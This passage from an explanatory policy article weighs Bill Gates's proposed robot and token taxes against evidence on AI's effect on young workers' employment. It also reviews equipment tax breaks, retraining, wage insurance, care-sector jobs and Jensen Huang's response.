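Bessen agreed with Gates more than his headline suggests. He expected further job losses in manufacturing, warehouses and truck driving, and warehouse work and driving were two of the three examples Gates had given Quartz. He also agreed that governments should pay for retraining. He disagreed about employment as a whole, relying partly on research showing that employment grew 1% to 2% faster in industries outside manufacturing that used more information technology. That is weak evidence that the technology caused the growth, since growing industries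 may buy more computers.

Robert Seamans made a more conditional objection in 2017. Quoted by Pringle, he said a robot tax would discourage investment and so lower growth. Where robots complement workers, he added, it would also reduce hiring and slow wage growth. It was unclear from the data then available how often robots complement workers.

The slow productivity growth that puzzled Summers also raised doubts about the diagnosis he had endorsed. Machines may have been displacing fewer people than he and Gates believed. Or displaced workers may have been moving into much less productive jobs, which would lower average productivity and support Gates's concern about them.

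### The Stanford study of young workers

Etzioni cited newer evidence in GeekWire that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. He added that the researchers saw no economy-wide displacement and that US unemployment was 4.1% in July.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and divides them into five groups. It then compares young workers in the two most exposed groups, which include software development and customer service, with workers of the same age in the other three.

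Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, youth employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 in other occupations. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

The two exposed groups are also broad, covering about 57% of the sample's 22-to-25-year-olds in November 2022. Total employment in that age group fell by only 1.9%, and employment at all ages rose by about 6%. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

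Etzioni's remark about "jobs that never get posted" fits the hiring pattern, since firms hired fewer young workers. Dismissals do not explain the gap, because young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and other occupations. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed occupations as in others, and total employment rose, so the sample shows little sign so far of the general loss of taxable wages that Gates expects.

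Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. They found that youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI, but not where they mostly work alongside it. This is close to Summers's distinction between saving labour and making it more productive. Researchers can draw this distinction roughly for a whole occupation, but a tax authority would have to draw it for each firm.

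The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Etzioni reported the numbers correctly but went beyond the study when he described the gap as "AI damage". Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and they wrote in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they did not regard any single study as definitive.

### Whether AI caused the gap

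Education accounts for up to half of the gap in youth employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that youth employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen behind by 18 percentage points, or by 9 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is the better guide if graduates were struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

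The gap is also much larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's payroll data, but in a large Census Bureau survey it was 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources' results are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the fall in job advertisements to rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and advertisements for jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Since then, advertisements for senior jobs have fallen roughly in parallel with those for junior ones. Etzioni is right that employers posted fewer jobs, but the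 decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

They also show how a general hiring slump can look like a loss of young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues replace the workers who age out of it.

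Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to both points. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed their 18-point estimate by only a tenth of a point, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. They found a similar pattern among 18-to-21-year-olds. Iscenko and Curto Millet's data on advertisements end in August 2025, before the gap most recently widened.

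*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau study based on government employment records, found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Tucker found that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. A sudden drop on that date is hard to attribute to interest rates, but it is also hard to believe that firms had replaced junior staff with AI within months. OpenAI did not release a business version of ChatGPT until August 2023, and late that year fewer than 10% of large US firms planned to use AI within six months. Firms could have held back on hiring because they expected better AI. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which employers who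 saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of its abilities but did not change their hiring plans.

Frank and colleagues studied unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025. The risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI tracked interest rates. It began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Claims data leave out people who have never had a job, the group that most concerns Etzioni, so Frank and colleagues also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. The data on first jobs end in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI made things worse for graduates in 2025 and 2026.

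A change in tax law is another possible cause. From 2022, US firms could no longer immediately deduct research costs, including software development, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the gap remains when they leave out computer occupations and technology firms.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026) supports that view with a national household survey. The paper scores how much of each occupation's work AI could do as it advanced from machine learning to chatbots and then to agents. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for every 12 points its score rose on a 100-point scale. Total employment showed no such decline, nor did youth employment in a comparison covering 2017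 to 2022.

The losses in that survey were mostly in office and customer service work, and among young people without a degree. Few were in programming. Remote work might account for up to half of the decline, but that estimate is imprecise. Etzioni's example of a customer centre that quietly loses its 40 staff therefore fits the evidence better than the usual example of an unemployed computer science graduate.

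Gates wrote in August that he was especially worried about young people entering the workforce. Fairlie and Wu (2026) quote this remark in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

| Study | What it measures | Data end | Result |
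|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22 to 25 at ADP's clients | June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| Tucker | Workers aged 22 to 24 in government records | Mid-2025 | 12% fall in exposed industries, mainly from fewer hires |
| Dominski and colleagues | Workers under 30 in a national survey | June 2026 | 8% fall for each 12-point rise in exposure |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment claims | October 2025 | Risk rose before ChatGPT, then levelled off |
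| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment of recent graduates | August 2026 | No significant rise |

These results are compatible. Young people are taking fewer jobs in exposed occupations, but many seem to find work elsewhere or stay out of the labour force, so unemployment has not risen with the shortfall. AI has probably contributed, especially to the widening of the shortfall since 2024, but none of these studies can measure its share. Whether young people find other work matters for the tax because the case for keeping someone in a job is much weaker when that person can find another.

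### What happened when the US made equipment cheaper

A tax break for machines affects employment in two ways. Suppose a factory employs 100 people. Cheaper machines let it do the same work with 95. But its costs also fall, so it can cut prices. If it then sells 12% more, it needs about 106 people. Economists call the loss of five jobs the substitution effect and the later gain the scale effect. A tax on machines would reverse both effects, so it could either raise or lower employment.

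In 2002, Congress began to let firms deduct part of the cost of equipment early. This helps a firm most if its equipment would otherwise take many years to deduct, so some industries gained much more than others, and researchers can use the difference to test how the tax break affected jobs. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, measured the share of workers in each US county who were in the industries that gained most. In New Jersey, the share was 16% in Hunterdon County and 56% in Atlantic County, 120 miles away.

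Before 2002, employment followed similar trends in counties where the tax break was worth more and counties where it was worth less. Afterwards, it grew faster where the tax break was worth more. A county at the 75th percentile of the tax break's value gained about 2.1% more employment than one at the 25th percentile. Earnings per worker did not rise.

The break lapsed after 2004. When it returned in 2008, firms increased investment even more than the first time, but the favoured counties gained no further jobs. Industries prone to automation had added jobs fastest in the early years and lost them fastest after 2006. Garrett and colleagues suggest that firms first used the temporary break to replace old equipment, but later expected it to last and reorganised production around machines. If so, the permanent write-off that Congress passed in 2025 may do less for jobs than the early results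 imply.

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) uses confidential Census Bureau data from 1997 to 2011 to compare the third of manufacturing plants that gained most from the tax break with the rest.

| Outcome | Difference at the plants that gained most |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment | +15.8% |
| Stock of equipment and other capital | +7.8% |
| All employment | +9.5% |
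| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other staff, such as office workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings | −2.7% |

Average earnings fell entirely because the plants hired more young and less educated workers. Productivity did not rise. Curtis and colleagues attribute about 90% of the increase in production workers to the scale effect. They also estimate that machines and production workers were complements, meaning that more of one made the other more useful. The figures are relative, and US manufacturing employment was shrinking over these years, so a plant could count as a success by losing fewer workers than others.

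Both studies are evidence against ending the write-off to protect factory jobs, whatever its merits as a source of revenue. They also suggest that the risk to jobs is not trivial, because employment responded clearly even though the break reduced the after-tax cost of new equipment by only about 2.25% on average from 2002 to 2012. A 7.65% charge, equal to the employer's payroll tax, would change costs by more than three times as much.

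South Korea's reduction of its credit raised the cost of automation equipment for large firms by two percentage points. The American tax break lowered equipment costs by a similar amount. If Korean factories responded as American ones did, the large firms would have hired less. That inference is weak because the Korean credit covers only automation equipment, while the American break covered almost all equipment.

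### Why robots can create jobs at one firm and destroy them nearby

Studies of how robots affect employment seem at first to conflict. Curtis and colleagues cite several in which firms that adopted robots later employed more people. But they also cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who helped produce the 2020 estimate of US taxes on labour and machines, showing that robots can reduce employment across a local area.

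Employment can rise at firms that install robots and still fall overall if those firms take business from the others. Suppose a town has three factories with 100 workers each. One installs robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while its two rivals lose customers and shrink to 90 each. A researcher who compares the factories would find that employment growth was 20 percentage points higher at the one with robots, even though total employment in the town fell from 300 to 290.

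A robot tax that stopped the purchase would have saved those ten jobs. But if the two rivals were in another country, the town would have gained ten jobs from the robots, and the tax would have prevented that. Summers had this situation in mind when he warned that a tax on technology would push production abroad.

The same problem limits the evidence on tax breaks. Garrett and colleagues counted all workers in each county, so their figures would include losses at local rivals but not at rivals in other states. They say they cannot tell whether the break raised or lowered employment nationally. Curtis and colleagues found similar results using state totals for each industry, which makes it less likely that the gains merely came at the expense of neighbouring plants.

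ITIF's *Increasing Investment in Capital Automation Would Help Manufacturing Workers* (2023) summarises work by Philippe Aghion and co-authors on French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017. Employment rose along with investment in automation at individual plants, at firms and across 255 industries. The industry figures include domestic rivals, so automating firms did not simply take jobs from French competitors in the same industry, though they could have taken them from foreign ones.

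The type of machine also matters. In the industries that Garrett and colleagues counted as gaining most, a third of the jobs were in hotels and restaurants, where new equipment might be an oven that still needs a cook. A firm usually buys a robot to do something a person would otherwise do. Evidence on the write-off therefore bears most directly on proposals to end it, and studies of robots are a better guide to a tax on robots alone. But the distinction may matter less in factories, because Curtis and colleagues found that the write-off raised employment more in industries that were more likely to adopt robots.

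### From factory equipment to AI software

The factory studies show that cheaper capital does not necessarily lead to fewer workers, and that a tax on all equipment could backfire. They cannot establish that the same is true of AI, because their data end in 2011 and 2012 and the equipment they studied mostly needed people to run it.

This difference matters because, on Bessen's argument, rising demand can preserve jobs only where people still do some of the work. In the earlier example, 40 clerks answered 400,000 enquiries a year. If AI handled 90% of enquiries, four clerks could answer the rest, and the number of enquiries would have to rise tenfold to keep all 40 employed. If AI handled every enquiry, no increase in demand would bring the clerks back. They would need other jobs, perhaps at firms that grow because customer service has become cheaper.

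The factory results are also less reassuring for office staff. Curtis and colleagues estimated that machines complemented production workers but could partly substitute for other staff. Office employment still rose at the favoured plants because they produced more, but it rose less than output. AI now affects office work most, and a firm that buys AI by the token may need few new staff to operate it.

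The studies of young workers also don't show what a token tax would do, because they compare occupations in which AI can do more or less of the work, not firms that paid different prices for it. A better test would be a tax that raised the price of AI for some firms but not for similar ones, much as the equipment tax break lowered the price of equipment for some firms but not others. Even then, the effect of a 3% tax might be too small to measure, since in the customer-service example it would take away less than 1% of what the firm saves by replacing its clerks.

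## The critics' alternatives and how well they work

Summers and Etzioni both said there were better ways to help displaced workers than the taxes they rejected. Summers listed major reforms of education and retraining, wage subsidies for groups with especially severe employment problems, investment in infrastructure and, possibly, public employment programmes. In GeekWire, Etzioni proposed taxing labour and capital equally and spending the proceeds on retraining and on topping up the pay of people who end up in lower-paid jobs. He also wanted to build up the care workforce and to rely on existing regulators to deal with harms other than lost jobs.

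Suppose a machine replaces the $50,000 worker from the earlier examples, who then becomes a care aide earning $34,900. The worker loses $15,100 a year, plus any wages lost while looking for work. An alternative to the robot tax has to make up a good part of that loss at a cost the government can afford.

### Retraining

The best evidence on American retraining comes from a randomised trial. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers assigned more than 34,000 people at over 200 federally funded job centres to one of three groups. The first could use every service, including funded training. The second got one-to-one help from staff but no funded training, and the third got only basic services such as job listings.

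The help from staff raised earnings by about $7,100, or 20%, over 30 months, according to *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs*, a summary by Mathematica, the research firm that ran the trial. The extra tax on those earnings covered the cost of the help. Mathematica also reported a second data source, which showed a gain of only $3,300, or 7%. The evidence on training was inconclusive, but it suggested that training did not raise earnings within the 30 months.

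Thirty months is a short time to judge training, because people earn little while they are in class. Some people who were refused federal money may also have trained elsewhere, which would make the funded training look less useful than it was. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, added that the results might have differed in a stronger economy or with better-funded programmes.

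Many people in that trial had low earnings and little work history. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, is closer to what Gates has in mind. It combines training with up to about two years of income support. The official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), compared participants with similar displaced workers outside the programme. It found that participants were much less likely to be employed in the first couple of years and still earned slightly less after four years, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, a review for Brookings (Jacobs, 2025). The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited the evaluation as a reason to let the programme expire.

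Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used a better comparison and found a more favourable result. Government investigators decide whether imports caused a layoff, and some approve more cases than others. Since cases reach them more or less at random, similar workers get help or miss out by luck. Those who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end they were no longer earning more each year.

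The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An evaluation that stops after four years counts nearly all the time people spend in class but only part of the time when they benefit from the training. The people who joined the programme may also have had worse prospects than the people Schochet and colleagues compared them with. The other study avoids that problem by relying on the chance assignment of investigators.

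Neither study is about AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant. It uses records of federally funded training from 2012 to 2024 to compare trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. The later gain, $12,000 a year, would make up most of the loss in the example.

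That estimate is probably too high. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, and matching them on age or past earnings can't remove that difference. Most of the gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, which seems to be the main way retraining helps office workers. In an earlier version of the paper, a New York Fed staff report, people who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

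Retraining workers for safer jobs requires knowing which jobs AI won't automate. Jacobs notes that people often retrain from one occupation at risk of automation into another. The federal programme of 1962, which Congress created partly in response to automation, trained men for machine shops and women for clerical work. Programmes that train people for particular industries have a much better record. Jacobs calls the evidence "overwhelmingly positive", but he doubts that a large programme would get the same results. Such courses may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

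### Wage insurance and wage subsidies

Etzioni also suggests spending the money on a form of wage insurance, which Shiller had wanted to pay for with a robot tax. The US has tried this in its programme for workers displaced by trade. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the training and instead receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. For the new care aide, that would be up to $7,550 a year, or $15,100 in all, though the programme also capped payments.

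In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the age limit as a natural test. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. The two groups should be almost identical, except that disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To allow for this, the researchers also looked at workers whose firms had applied unsuccessfully for trade assistance. Those workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so it could not have caused any change at 50 among them.

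In the two years after losing their jobs, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed. Over four years they earned $18,000 more, excluding the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of that gain came from returning to work about three months sooner, and the effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year. Lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue more than covered what the government paid out.

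Much of the $18,000 depends on the adjustment for disability insurance. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a short summary of the study, shows a gain of about $10,000 without it. That is still large for a programme with no net cost to the government.

Supporters of wage insurance expected it to help people leave declining industries, but eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry. It therefore helps people return to work without making their next job any safer from AI. But the people in the study were around 50, close to the age of the construction worker Gates wants to protect by reserving jobs. For that worker, Hyman, Kovak and Leive offer better evidence for wage insurance than anyone has offered for Human Reserved.

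Wage insurance is a poor fit for the young people Etzioni thinks AI hurts first. A graduate who has never had an office job has no former wage, so an ordinary scheme would pay them nothing.

A Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, may offer a way round this problem. It paid single parents on welfare half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark, provided they found full-time work within a year. According to Hyman, Kovak and Leive, its effects were very similar to those of the American scheme, and it also paid for itself. Under a similar scheme with a benchmark of $50,000, a graduate who took a $30,000 job in a café would get $10,000 a year. This is closer to the targeted wage subsidy that Summers suggested. But the subsidy would also go to graduates who would have worked in the café anyway, so the government might not recover its money.

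How many people use such schemes depends partly on the rules. Another Canadian trial offered displaced workers 75% of their lost wages for two years, a higher rate than the American scheme, but few people used it, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and take-up was also low. One-off bonuses for finding work quickly have also raised employment by much less than wage insurance has, but the bonuses were much smaller.

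Some places would use severance pay instead, as San Mateo County's scheme for robots does. Severance usually depends on past wages and years of service, so it pays some people too much and others too little, according to IZA World of Labor. Two clerks with the same wages and years of service would get the same amount even if one found an equally good job the next week and the other took the $15,100 pay cut.

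| Programme | Comparison | Average gain in earnings per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one job search help | Random assignment | $1,300 to $2,800 | 30 months |
| Funded training | Random assignment | No clear gain | 30 months |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Lenient and strict investigators | About $5,000 | 10 years |
| Training for AI-exposed workers | Matched job seekers | About $12,000 | 2022 to 2024 |
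| Wage insurance | Just over and just under 50 | About $4,500, plus the payments | 4 years |

The most reliable gains replace less than a third of the $15,100 loss, and they come from programmes in which fairly few people got help. If wage insurance leads one job seeker to find work sooner, someone else may miss out on that job, and a study that compares individuals will not measure that person's loss. Hyman, Kovak and Leive acknowledge that their cost calculation might not hold if the scheme covered many more workers.

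### Infrastructure and public jobs

Summers's last two suggestions, infrastructure and public employment, would create work directly. Infrastructure work would suit a displaced builder much better than the 40 clerks from the customer centre. Public employment could suit both, but it costs far more per person than wage insurance. A public job at $50,000 costs the government $53,825 with the employer's payroll tax. The government gets $7,650 of that back in payroll tax, so the net cost before counting income tax is $46,175, about six times the $7,550 wage insurance payment. The public also gets a year of somebody's work, which wage insurance doesn't provide.

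Casar's bill is the closest current proposal to what Summers had in mind. Summers presented public jobs as an alternative to taxing technology, but the bill would fund them with a token tax.

### The care workforce

Etzioni recalled in GeekWire that he had argued nine years earlier, in a *WIRED* article, for moving displaced workers into care jobs. Even then, he thought pay would have to rise to attract them, at considerable cost. Gates had much the same hope in 2017, but he also wanted displaced workers to go into teaching, which Etzioni's plan leaves out.

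Gates has since become more doubtful, and Etzioni's view on this subject is now closer to Gates's 2017 view than Gates's own is. In August 2026 Goryachev, a blogger, quoted Gates as saying that you can't tell a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction to go and work in elder care.

Etzioni's figures are accurate. *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, a page from the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives median pay of $34,900 in May 2024 and about 765,800 openings a year from 2024 to 2034. The day after Gates published his essay, the bureau issued new projections for 2025 to 2035. *America Will Need Nearly 850,000 More Home Care Workers by 2035* (2026), a press release from the home care company 24 Hour Caregivers, puts the new figure at 760,500 openings a year, so the update barely changes Etzioni's argument.

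But only about 10% of these openings are new jobs. In the projections Etzioni used, the number of aides grows by 739,800 over the decade, or about 74,000 a year. The other openings arise because aides leave for other occupations or stop working. On those figures, roughly one aide in seven leaves each year. Higher pay would therefore help both to attract new aides and to keep existing ones.

The $34,900 figure also overstates typical pay, because it is the median hourly wage of $16.78 multiplied by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, and many care workers work part time. PHI (2025), an organisation that studies and campaigns for care workers, puts median annual earnings at just under $26,000 for direct care workers, a slightly wider group that includes nursing assistants. More than a third of these workers live in low-income households.

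The displaced $50,000 worker could quickly train as an aide, because aides learn on the job in a short time and employers ask for no experience. The obstacle is the pay cut. Only one in ten aides earns more than $44,190, so even a worker who became good at the job would earn less than before.

Raising aides' pay to $49,500, the median for all occupations, would cost $14,600 a year per aide. Employers could hardly give the raise to new aides but not to experienced ones, so all 4.35 million would have to get it. If they all worked full time, the total would be about $63 billion a year. A robot tax of $7,650 per machine would have to apply to 8.3 million machines to raise that much. The actual cost would be lower because some aides work part time, and a smaller raise might be enough, but Etzioni did not say how much he would spend.

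He gave low pay and a crackdown on immigration as reasons to expect shortages to continue. A third of home care aides are immigrants. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) also linked slower projected job growth across the economy to a sharp fall in immigration. But if AI displaced many office workers, some would take care jobs even at current wages. That would ease the shortage, but competition for jobs could hold down pay for existing care workers.

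Care looks large enough to absorb many of them. In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS projects that office and administrative jobs will fall by 752,100 from 2025 to 2035, while care aide jobs will grow by 847,300. But these projections don't show whether care could cope with the upheaval Gates predicts, because they assume full employment in 2035 and technological progress at its historical pace. BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

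Etzioni would use machines such as ElliQ, an AI companion, for the hours that aides can't cover. He is on the board of the company that makes it. His example is Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone in Washington state. ElliQ talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. Etzioni cited no trial, and one satisfied user is not evidence that ElliQ improves people's health or reduces the number of aides they need.

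### Where the money would come from

Summers's phrase "suitable taxes and transfers" doesn't specify what a government should tax. Etzioni is more specific. His equal tax treatment would raise money from machines, if it is read in the way that fits his support for the robot tax. Whether it would raise enough depends on what happens to the worker.

In the example, the government pays the new care aide $15,100 in wage insurance over two years. It also collects less payroll tax, since the tax on $34,900 is $5,340 a year instead of $7,650. That shortfall adds up to $11,550 over the machine's five-year life, bringing the total cost to $26,650. The table excludes income tax, corporate tax and interest.

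| Yearly charge on the machine | Revenue over five years | Left after wage insurance and lost payroll tax |
|---|---|---|
| $3,825, the employer's half of payroll tax | $19,125 | −$7,525 |
| $7,650, both halves | $38,250 | $11,600 |

The smaller charge, which makes the tax treatment of worker and machine equal, would not pay for Etzioni's plan, but the larger one would, with some money left for retraining. If the worker never finds another job, however, the government loses the full $7,650 a year in payroll tax, and even the larger charge would only replace that revenue, leaving nothing to support the worker.

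The programmes that pay for themselves have the same problem. Job search help and wage insurance recover their cost because people go back to work sooner and pay tax on their wages. If AI left too few jobs or cut wages sharply, both workers and the government would gain less. These alternatives are cheapest when displaced workers can find other work, and Gates argues for a new tax because he fears that many won't.

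Summers's preference for a larger pie is still compatible with help on that scale if the government taxes something other than wages. Korinek and Lockwood recommend a consumption tax. Summers himself has suggested only the very broad taxes he mentioned to Brunnermeier.

### Jensen Huang's answer to Gates

Two days after Gates's essay, Fortune reported a reply from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips run many leading AI models. In a Fox Business interview quoted by Pringle (2026) in *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, Huang disagreed with the proposal to tax robots and tokens because he disagreed with Gates's diagnosis, saying "I don't see what he sees". Unlike Summers and Etzioni, Huang expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

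Huang argued that productive companies hire more people rather than laying them off, because they want to grow. This argument relies on the scale effect, and the American evidence for that effect comes from factory equipment that still needed people to operate it. He expected demand for skilled trades in particular, since data centres need electricians and plumbers. He accepted that AI would disrupt many jobs and said "we have to be sensible about that", but he didn't name a programme to help the people who held those jobs.

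He also has a commercial interest, because a token tax would make it more expensive to use what his customers build with Nvidia's chips.

Huang said he favoured taxes and that there were "probably lots of different ways to approach this", but he named no alternative to the taxes Gates wanted. The closest he has come is accepting higher taxes on the very rich, including himself. In April, he told an audience at Stanford that he was staying in California despite a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Fortune (2026) reported that the proposal had led Mark Zuckerberg and the founders of Google to leave. In October, Burleigh (2026), in *As billionaires fight a tax hike, Jensen Huang says paying $8 billion*, reported that Huang called paying $8 billion a "privilege".

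A wealth tax would avoid the weakness in Summers's and Etzioni's plans, since the owners of AI companies should get richer as wages shrink. Spending $8 billion on wage insurance would cover the $15,100 payment for about 530,000 workers. But a one-time tax could fund that only once, and billionaires can move to another state more easily than companies can move a warehouse. A federal tax would be harder to escape. Ro Khanna, who shared the stage with Huang at Stanford and later backed Casar's token tax, introduced a bill with Bernie Sanders in March for an annual 5% federal wealth tax. Huang's remarks about California don't show that he supports that bill.
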